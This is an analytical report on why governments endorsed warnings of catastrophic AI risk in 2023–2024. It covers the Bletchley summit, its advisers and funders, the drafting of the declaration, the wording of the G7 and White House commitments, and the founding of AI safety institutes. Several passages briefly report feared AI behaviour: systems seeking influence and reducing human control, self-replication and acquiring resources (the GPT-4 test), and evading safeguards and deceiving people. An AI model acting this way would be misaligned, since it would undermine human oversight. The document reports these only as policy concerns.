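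Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave MPs a fuller explanation a week after it ended. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that companies would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4. He said that more spending had reliably produced more capable models, but that even the developers could not predict what those capabilities would be, and that almost anyone would be able to use them. He thought the risk from the models of the day was "relatively low". Clifford gave MPs an argument they could check rather than asking them to trust an authority. But he was also defending an event he had helped run, and his evidence does not show that Sunak had reasoned this way in May.

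Sunak also had diplomatic reasons for choosing the subject. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) quotes Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, as saying that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in the G7 and elsewhere. The same article reports that researchers and civil society leaders thought Sunak was courting technology companies while the economy struggled. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, said that Sunak had started sounding the alarm only after the open letter in March. Sunak may still have believed in the danger, but White's explanation suggests that the summit's focus on catastrophe is an imperfect guide to how highly officials ranked it among the risks of AI.

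### The taskforce and its advisers

On 18 June the UK government announced that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, would chair the taskforce and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Hogarth had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, signed the March letter calling for a pause, and written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research before the summit a key part of a job that ministers had earlier described mostly in terms of growth.

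Hogarth took up the post on 12 June, nearly three weeks after the Downing Street meeting, so his taskforce cannot explain why Sunak first became concerned. More likely, Sunak was already concerned and chose Hogarth for that reason. Once in post, Hogarth could influence which experts the government heard from next.

Hogarth also had money in the industry. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists investments in four companies within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three at their June 2023 value, so that he would not profit from anything after his appointment, and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in. These measures dealt with the obvious financial conflict. They could not remove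 any views he had formed as an investor, but ministers had presumably appointed him partly for his knowledge of the sector.

Clifford is more likely to have influenced the decisions of that spring. TIME reported that he was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies and helped to design the taskforce. He was also chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies. The firm's investors included Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The UK government has published a declaration of Clifford's interests for a later post as an adviser on AI opportunities, but it does not establish which interests he held in 2023.

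The Byline Times article, by the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens, alleges more broadly that a small network had captured British policy. Its evidence is mostly links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people see advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and to Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to that movement. David Krueger, one of two expert researchers listed on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from organisations in the movement. Paul Christiano, another member, had worked at OpenAI and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the advisory board, had founded a research institute in Montreal that took several million dollars from Google. The department responsible for the taskforce did not respond when the reporters asked how it managed such conflicts.

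Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture when he appeared before MPs. He said that only seven very large corporations had to open their models to safety testing and that small firms faced no new burden. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside him, said that critics had "massively oversold" the division between people worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones. One of the taskforce's demonstrations at the summit showed a model giving less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class.

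But some of Mian's evidence supports the critics. He told the committee that before the summit his department had relied on "quite a small set of organisations" for technical expertise, and that officials had come to know Bengio through Hogarth's advisory board. By then Bengio had agreed to chair a scientific report on behalf of all 28 countries at the summit. Bengio was eminent enough that governments might have chosen him anyway, and the board also included someone from outside any movement of philanthropists, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Even so, by Mian's account, the government had met some of its most important advisers through other advisers.

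These links show that the advisers knew one another, but not why they held their views. A funder worried about AI will naturally give money to researchers who are already worried. The advisers resemble an epistemic community, and the government had good reason to consult one, because hardly any civil servants had the relevant skills. But people who share funders, colleagues and assumptions may also make the same mistakes.

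### Fellows, think tanks and Biden's executive order

Politico made a similar charge about the United States that autumn, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays for technology specialists to work in government. By late 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow straight from OpenAI.

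Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, select applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or assign them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said applicants need not hold any particular worldview. The senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions. Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it had grown because Congress had so few technical staff of its own.

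The RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US government, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. That April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that the plan was not yet final and that strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing RAND's work.

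President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The Daily Beast wrote that RAND had "heavily shaped" it, which is plausible. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, and Alstott had worked there too, so both would have been advising former colleagues. Two parts of the order also match RAND's interests. One required developers of the most advanced models to report their training runs and safety tests, and the other told agencies that fund life sciences to guard against the use of AI to make dangerous biological materials. In replying to Politico, Hiday discussed RAND's recommendations in general but not its part in the order.

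However, "heavily shaped" could mean that RAND supplied the text of a clause, or only that officials found its advice useful. The order also dealt with discrimination, lost jobs and American leadership in AI, which had little to do with catastrophe. It did not create the licensing system that Matheny and Alstott favoured, but this is only weak evidence against RAND's influence, because a president has much less power than Congress to create one.

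The White House had also heard from people who thought the danger was exaggerated. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, told Politico that the focus on catastrophe was "speculative science fiction". Vice-President Kamala Harris's office helped get civil society leaders invited to Bletchley, according to a source quoted by ITPro Today. The American government therefore seems to have drawn on several groups of advisers who disagreed, while Sunak's summit team relied more heavily on one.

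### Did companies promote the danger for their own benefit?

Many critics went further and argued that AI companies had talked up the risk of catastrophe because it was good for business. This can explain the governments' endorsements only if the companies promoted the idea, stood to gain from it, and promoted it for that reason, and if governments believed them.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promoted the idea of catastrophic AI risk. They signed the extinction statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic sent executives to brief officials. But the industry was divided. A former British official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained about the summit's emphasis on safety: "You're putting people off AI." This is one person's memory of a private remark, but it suggests that Meta saw warnings of catastrophe as a threat to its business.

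Whether companies stood to gain is less clear. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the leading firms, because few others could afford to comply. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs only on companies that already had vast resources, which would help smaller rivals. Both have a point, because a start-up that builds on somebody else's model would escape the rules, but one that wanted to train a rival to GPT-4 would find it harder to catch up.

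Companies could also benefit if warnings about the future distracted politicians from present harms. British policy offers some support for this. Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of AI and said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Less than two weeks later, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, included no AI bill. Mian told MPs that officials had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. But ministers had already favoured light regulation in March, before Sunak began warning of catastrophe, so the warnings may have made no difference.

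Motive is the weakest part of the argument. Politico documented many financial and personal ties between the funders and the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, for example, and Altman had led an investment in Moskovitz's software company. But Moskovitz promised to give any returns from Anthropic to philanthropy, and Levine called the idea that money motivated the group "misguided". Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were also warning about AI in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which counts against a purely commercial explanation. Executives could have sincerely held a belief that also suited their companies, and outsiders have no good way to tell sincerity from self-interest.

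AI companies have often resisted actual rules, which is some evidence that they did not want regulation as a barrier against competitors. Altman did urge Congress to license advanced AI, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The companies also resisted Britain's request for model weights that summer. More recently, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have attacked AI safety campaigners as "doomers". In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

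This behavior is consistent with companies that want credit for warning people but prefer to choose their own obligations. Companies that were simply using fear to obtain strict rules would behave differently. But interests can change a great deal in three years, so what OpenAI's political allies did in 2026 is little evidence of what Altman wanted in 2023.

Governments listened to the companies, but also to scientists with different interests. Hinton had resigned from Google before he signed the statement. Bengio was a university professor, although Google had helped to fund his institute. Even if every company had kept quiet in 2023, ministers would still have heard the warning from some of the field's best-known researchers.

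Ministers could also have heard the opposite view from academics with no evident commercial stake. Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought the emphasis on catastrophe drew attention away from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. Venkatasubramanian asked what the claims of catastrophe were based on and how likely they were to come true. These were reasonable questions, especially as Clifford himself thought the current risk fairly low. A government that followed Hinton or Bengio was therefore choosing one side of a disagreement among experts. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, takes a position between the two sides in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but argues that the movements most concerned with them receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's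 ambitions.

People with very different aims have since taken up the charge against the funders. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. Fortune (2025) reported that his evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Many other differences between the two countries could explain that gap. Raji had worried that the same funders would protect the big AI companies, whereas Sacks, who favours very little regulation, complained that they were holding the industry back. Both critics can point to the same grants, but it is impossible to tell from the grants alone which of them is right about the effect.

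### Later jobs in the industry

Several of the people involved have since gone to work for AI companies. In 2025 Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, and he also advises Microsoft. In *Business appointment application* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the official body that reviews former ministers' jobs, found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the expectation of the Anthropic job. He had no one-to-one meetings with the company as prime minister, but met it at the Downing Street roundtable in May 2023. He said that Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. The committee accepted that some of his policies could be seen as beneficial to Anthropic, and it barred him from lobbying the British government for the company until two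 years after he left office.

Clifford's move caused more trouble. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its relations with governments outside North America. He was still chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state body that funds high-risk science and holds a commercial licence with Anthropic. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a "clear conflict of interest". Officials had known of his plans since 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Clifford nevertheless decided on 6 September to resign as chair, and agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* points out that nobody has alleged he did anything improper.

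These jobs do not show that both men were already serving the industry in 2023, because AI companies have good reasons to hire a former prime minister, or the organiser of an international summit, whatever that person's motives were in office. How far Sunak's job should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that he would get the job if he had shaped his policy to please the companies, divided by the probability that he would get it if he had not.

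Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Sunak was trying to please the companies, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that he would have had a 40 percent chance of a later job in AI if he was, and a 30 percent chance if he was not. Then:

new odds = (1/4) × (0.40/0.30) = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25 percent, so learning about the job should raise the suspicion only from 20 to 25 percent. Evidence that Sunak had discussed a job while in office would raise it much more, because such evidence would be very unlikely if he had no such motive. The committee reported none, though it relied largely on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it. Even without a promise from anyone, ministers may go easy on an industry because they know it hires former ministers, which could influence policy without leaving any record.

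A job in the industry is also no guide to which view of the danger someone will favour. Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, was working for Meta when he reportedly complained that the summit would put people off AI. Hogarth's shares and Clifford's investors matter more to the decisions of 2023 than anyone's later job, because both men already had those interests when they took up their roles for the summit.

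## Who wrote the words that other governments signed?

Most of the governments at Bletchley received the warning about catastrophic harm already written. British officials had put it in a draft dated 16 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, and the other governments could accept it, soften it or try to remove it. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes enough of a leaked copy to show some of what changed before the summit. The governments' comments on the draft are not public, so outsiders can rarely tell who asked for a change.

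### The negotiations

Sunak's two representatives were Matt Clifford, a technology investor who knew the AI companies, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford who had been the prime minister's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the G7 and G20. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Jonathan Black*, he had also been a principal negotiator of Britain's exit from the EU.

Clifford spent only about ten weeks on the summit. On 4 September the government published five objectives, and the first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI "and the need for action", so the hosts knew roughly what they wanted the other governments to conclude. Officials aimed to settle the wording of the declaration by 25 October. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain published its discussion paper on the capabilities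 and risks of frontier AI the same day. If the timetable held, the other governments had agreed to the warning by the time the hosts published their main case for it, though they may have seen the paper early.

Many of the governments that signed had done little work of their own. Matt Clifford told the technology newsletter ChinaTalk that he was surprised how few countries, apart from the United States and China, had considered what AI would do to their economies and societies. Cuéllar (2023) noted in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that many of the digital ministers at the summit were the first in their countries to hold such a post. Clifford had an interest in making Britain look advanced, but his remark is still hard to reconcile with the idea that 28 governments each studied the danger and reached the same view.

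The hosts wanted China's signature most and expected it to be the hardest to get. They decided early to invite China, although some members of Sunak's party objected. Clifford travelled to Beijing with colleagues and found that they were "pushing on an open door". Staff at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, gave a presentation on models that replicate themselves and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Clifford thought their list of risks looked much like one from an effective altruism forum, but he did not know whether they had taken it from there. ChinaTalk's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, assumed that they had. If so, the Chinese and British experts were drawing on the same network before their governments negotiated.

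Clifford thought the Chinese government took part because it felt far behind in AI that autumn, as American export controls on chips seemed to be working, and so had a reason to talk. This explanation has little to do with the danger. He doubted that even the declaration would have been possible a few months later, when Chinese chips were improving. This is a British negotiator's guess about Chinese motives, but if he was right, China's signature depended partly on the state of the chip industry.

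China's part in the summit was also smaller than some reports suggested. Cuéllar, who attended as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote a week later that China had signed a commitment to test models before release. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the hosts had never planned to include China in that agreement, which covered nine companies, the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Clifford's account is more reliable because he helped design the two sessions. Carnegie had advised the British on parts of the summit and had argued for a testing commitment, which may have led Cuéllar to describe the result too generously.

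Much less is public about what the Americans wanted. Clifford told MPs that his team had spoken to the White House and the Commerce Department weekly and then daily. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, could only presume that Sunak had obtained American consent to China's invitation. The best evidence of American unease concerns the summit's emphasis. In a video published with Perrigo's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023), Vice-President Harris tells reporters that part of the American role had been to require an appreciation of "the full spectrum of risk". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Perrigo that the summit's scope seemed to have widened late on to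 include nearer-term harms. American pressure or complaints from civil society could explain the widening, but no public document links a particular sentence to Washington.

When MPs asked Clifford which points had been hardest to agree, he declined to describe the negotiations. He named three subjects that remained unsettled: whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to use and modify, whether problems such as bias count as safety issues, and whether a few countries should control the technology. He also said the definition of frontier AI had been contentious. The declaration does not mention open models, and it defines the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so the signatories did not have to agree on a threshold.

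Some delegates at Bletchley Park could not see how governments reached decisions. Vidushi Marda, a nonprofit delegate based in Bangalore, told Perrigo that the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

### From "dangerous" to "significant"

The leaked passages match sentences in the final declaration closely enough to compare them directly.

| British draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
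|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
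| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| AI "must be" human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" all of these |

The word "dangerous" appears four times in the leaked passages and never in the declaration. Most of the other changes also weaken the draft's wording, though "serious" is arguably stronger than "significant". The draft ranked misuse and loss of control as the most significant of the frontier risks, and the declaration drops the ranking.

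The largest change was to the passage about AI systems that seek influence. The draft described a machine that works against people for its own purposes. The declaration instead refers to "alignment", AI researchers' term for whether a system does what people intend. A failure of alignment could mean a machine pursuing power, but it could also mean ordinary software doing the wrong thing, so governments could accept the new wording whether they took the original fear seriously or thought it sounded like science fiction. Because "alignment" is a technical term, somebody familiar with the field probably suggested it. The European Commission is unlikely to have requested the deletion, because Milligan and Deutsch report that it wanted attention to the loss of control over advanced systems.

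The word "catastrophic" remained in the text after all this. Officials evidently went through the frontier passage almost word by word, and Bloomberg had put the phrase "catastrophic harm" in a headline on 19 October, so few delegations can have missed it. Presumably no government objected strongly enough to have it removed.

### What the signatories asserted

Six of the declaration's about thirty sentences form the paragraph on frontier risk, and those six make claims of quite different strength.

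The Bletchley Declaration states outright that "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", but that statement doesn't indicate how large the risks are. The declaration says only that "substantial risks may arise" and that there is "potential for" catastrophic harm. When the signatories write that they are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, they describe their own attitude rather than the risks themselves. They also admit that the capabilities of these models are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". At the end of the paragraph, they call "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of ways to address them urgent, but they do not say the same about putting any of those ways into practice.

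Outside that paragraph, the signatories stated outright that AI "poses significant risks", but they were referring to its use in areas such as housing, employment and justice. Most of the remaining text covers the United Nations' development goals, the digital divide between rich and poor countries, human rights, and help for developing countries that want to build up their own AI.

The G20 had already agreed on some of this, so British officials did not have to invent much of it. At New Delhi in September 2023, the G20 leaders, including those of China, India and the United States, listed the issues that responsible AI must address. These include human rights, transparency, explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, privacy and data protection. The Bletchley Declaration lists the same issues in the same order. The G20 leaders also promised an approach to regulation that "maximizes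 the benefits and takes into account the risks". The Bletchley Declaration uses the same phrase, with British spelling, and the G20's term "pro-innovation".

Two texts are very unlikely to share a list that long by chance. The borrowed passages made the declaration easier to sign, because fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley belonged to the G20 and their diplomats knew that their leaders had accepted these passages seven weeks earlier. Black had been a G20 sherpa and would have known how useful such language is, but there is no record of who inserted it. The G20 leaders had not warned of catastrophe, so the frontier paragraph was the new part of the declaration.

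The frontier paragraph contains several kinds of what diplomats call constructive ambiguity, wording that each side can read in its own way. "Potential" sets no minimum probability, so an official who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten thousand can sign beside one who puts it at one in five. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the published summary of one discussion that same day described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and no existential risk. A government could agree with that and still sign the declaration, because the declaration gives no dates. The harm may also be "deliberate or unintentional", so a state that feared only terrorists with biological weapons could sign without accepting any claim about machines escaping control.

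The commitments are equally flexible. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and "appropriate" occurs nine times in the text, counting "context-appropriate". They also allowed twice for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which could be read as permitting both the risk categories in the EU's AI Act and Britain's lack of any such act. Clifford told MPs that the negotiators had to keep the text "relatively high-level". He called it "the sense of the countries" and said that it created no formal obligations.

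A government could sign the declaration without having any say in its wording. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, nearly a year after the others had fixed the text, though it may well have agreed with all of it.

### What governments said in their own words

If governments already believed that AI could be catastrophic, we would expect some of them to have said so in speeches and documents they wrote themselves. A few did so that autumn, but most prominent statements were about other subjects.

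China published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, while the British draft was circulating. The Chinese government wrote of unpredictable risks, called for AI to remain under human control and proposed joint action against terrorists who misuse it. These points are compatible with the Bletchley text, but the initiative contains no warning of catastrophe. Much of it defends every country's right to develop AI and objects to technological monopolies. At Bletchley the vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, again stressed that countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI. Some Chinese academics went further than their government and, as Meyer noted, joined Western scientists in signing a stronger statement than the declaration.

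India's representative, the junior technology minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar, compared AI with social media. He said governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on the internet and were now living with toxicity and misinformation. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, also dwelt on disinformation when he spoke about generative AI at a United Nations forum in Kyoto on 9 October. Both men were worried about harms that had already begun.

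France came close to contradicting the text it had signed. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, and Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, noted reports that disagreements over foundation models could derail it. In a joint paper that November, France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. They wanted foundation model developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Less than three weeks earlier, all three had endorsed a declaration that located potential catastrophe in the "capabilities of these AI models". The two positions differ greatly in emphasis, though they can be reconciled, since a capability does harm only when somebody or something uses it. The three governments took the milder position when legal duties for their own companies were at stake.

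The American position was mixed. In a speech at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit, Harris acknowledged that AI could help make biological weapons that endanger millions of people. She then argued that the word "existential" should cover more than that. If an elderly man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Michael Frank, who wrote the CSIS commentary, interpreted this as a diplomatic version of the critics' case against the summit.

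The clearest warning from outside Britain came from the European Commission. In her State of the Union address on 13 September, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, read out a sentence about the risk of extinction. This was a month before the leaked draft, so the negotiations cannot explain her concern. But the sentence came from the Center for AI Safety, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed it.

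Even the hosts varied their message. Perrigo reports that on the eve of the summit the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that "the biggest risk" was missing out on AI's opportunities. She may have tailored her remarks to an industry audience, as Harris may have tailored hers partly to American civil rights groups. A handful of statements cannot represent everything that eight governments and the Commission thought, but they suggest that the sentence about catastrophic harm reflected the priorities of Britain and the Commission much better than those of China, India, Japan or France.

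### From the White House to Hiroshima and Seoul

The G7 governments had meanwhile been working on a more specific text, which began as a set of promises by companies. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous abilities. The commitments listed what to look for.

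The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct followed on 30 October, with a similar list in its first action point. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers described two kinds of severe risk in language that partly overlaps with both.

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | systems that "lower barriers to entry for weapons development" | "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors, for weapons development" | capability to help "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons |
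| Cyberattacks | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | not one of the two kinds of severe risk |
| Exception for cyber defence | such capabilities "might be appropriate to include in a system" | such capabilities "might be appropriate to include in a system" | none |
| Self-replication | capacity of models to "make copies of themselves" | models "making copies of themselves", or training other models | "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval |

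The exception for cyber defence is the strongest evidence that the two texts share a source. Many governments might independently worry about cyberattacks, but they would not all add that the same abilities may be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Either the G7 negotiators copied the White House text or both groups worked from a common draft. The White House text came three months earlier and the United States is a member of the G7, so American officials probably brought the wording to the negotiations.

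The negotiators added nuclear risks, critical infrastructure and threats to democratic values to the list, which suggests that officials from several countries read it and worked on it. The White House had also consulted 20 other governments, including Britain and Japan, about the company commitments, and 18 of them later attended the Bletchley summit. Some of the wording we think of as American may have started as a suggestion from one of those governments.

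It is harder to say who first thought of testing for self-replication. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. Christiano later joined the British taskforce. Researchers therefore had the idea, and at least one company had used it, before any of these governments wrote it down. This is consistent with an epistemic community whose members supply concepts to several governments. It does not show that the companies dictated the G7 code, because the White House negotiated the commitments with them and may have asked for things they did not want.

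Shared staff also help explain the common vocabulary. Emran Mian, the senior British official, told MPs that the same officials worked on the G7 process and set up the summit. Clifford said that the British and Americans used "a very similar vocabulary or taxonomy of risks". The seven G7 countries and the EU had endorsed a more detailed list of dangers than the declaration's before they arrived at Bletchley. The declaration may have been the first such text the other 21 countries had seen.

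At Seoul, companies again made commitments first and governments followed, this time within two days. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's "severe risks" would be intolerable unless they could reduce them. The next day, the ministers' statement also used the terms "severe risks" and "thresholds". Britain and South Korea co-hosted the summit and announced the company commitments, so the same officials could have helped write both texts, and the order of publication doesn't show who wrote what. Mian had told MPs after Bletchley that Britain "set a lot of the tram lines" for later summits by hosting the first.

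The Seoul ministers were much more specific than the Bletchley signatories. They described models that evade safeguards, deceive people and replicate themselves, which restored something close to the sentence about influence-seeking systems that had disappeared in October 2023. There may be several reasons China did not sign the Seoul statement, but its absence fits a pattern in which more substantive texts had fewer or more closely allied supporters.

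### A diplomatic achievement or a courtesy?

People who negotiate such texts value them for reasons that do not depend on how strongly each government believes them, or on whether signatories such as China and Britain fear the same thing. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the hosts had always expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin". He wanted something in writing from a moment when China and the West were willing to talk, so that officials could return to it when relations were worse. Cuéllar called the summit "a major diplomatic achievement" and thought the personal relationships mattered about as much as the commitments. IAPS's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a summary of research on the later summits, lists the declaration among the series' early achievements.

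Shared language can also change what governments do later. An official who wants money to test models can cite a declaration that the minister has signed, and other states can ask what came of its promises. These effects are what matter to a diplomat, but anyone treating the declaration as evidence has to ask why governments accepted it.

Critics doubted that there was much agreement to record. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* contrasted the joint text with "a glaring international divergence" over the future of AI. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, thought the summit succeeded on its own narrow terms, but wrote that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership (Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*). A wish to humour the host plausibly explains why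 a government with no settled view might sign a text that places no burden on it. It is a less convincing explanation for the Commission, which had already gone further than the declaration, or for the United States, which issued an executive order on AI that week.

Martin, who was at the summit, described "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" among three groups: people who feared human extinction, optimists such as the delegates from Meta, and a middle group, including himself, who thought the risks were real, separate and manageable. The hosts' own summary refers to "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI" but also reports a range of views about which risks to put first. Martin still thought the summit had been worth holding, because the alternative was no conversation at all.

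Outsiders could easily misread the compromise, because "catastrophic" in the declaration could describe a single devastating attack as well as a risk to humanity. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the signatories had all agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity".

Martin also recalled that a decade or two earlier, governments had warned "in good faith but quite wrongly" of a "Cyber 9/11" or a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". In his view, they spent effort on a threat that barely existed, while ordinary software flaws allowed theft and intimidation on an industrial scale. Sincere, well-informed officials in several governments made this mistake, though one failed forecast about computer networks cannot settle a question about AI.

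## Why did so many states found AI safety institutes within two years?

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) counts ten jurisdictions that had launched one by February 2025. Most of these governments had very little experience to go on when they made the decision, and several gave the role to bodies they already had. The institutes are therefore weak evidence that each government independently became concerned enough to want its own officials to test frontier models.

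### Ten bodies, few of them new

It is hard to say exactly which bodies count as AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted seven in October 2024. Some had other names and were included partly because they filled the role of an institute at international meetings, so the count depends partly on which bodies governments sent to those meetings.

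The table below combines figures from Araujo and colleagues, Singer and colleagues, and CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey by a European think tank. Most figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Body | Date | Parent body | Budget | Staff | Stated functions | New or existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Safety Institute | Nov 2023 (taskforce from Apr 2023) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100m at first, about £50m a year | Over 100 | Testing, research, international coordination | New |
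| United States: AI Safety Institute | Nov 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $10m for 2024/25 | About a dozen | Testing, research, standards | New |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Feb 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | – | Studying test methods, standards | New |
| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m to set up | – | Enforcing the AI Act, codes of practice, testing | Regulator given the role |
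| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | 2022, given the role in May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | $37m to set up | – | Research, testing | Existing |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Funded Apr 2024 | – | C$50m over five years | – | Testing | Network of existing bodies |
| South Korea | Joined plans for a network of institutes, May 2024 | – | – | – | – | – |
| France: evaluation centre, then a national institute (INESIA) | July 2024, Jan 2025 | Two public laboratories ran the centre | Unclear | – | Research, testing | Network of existing bodies |
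| India | Jan 2025 | – | – | – | – | Network of existing bodies |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Feb 2025 | Unclear, has its address at Tsinghua University | None of its own apparent | None of its own apparent | Representing China abroad, advising the government | Network of existing bodies |

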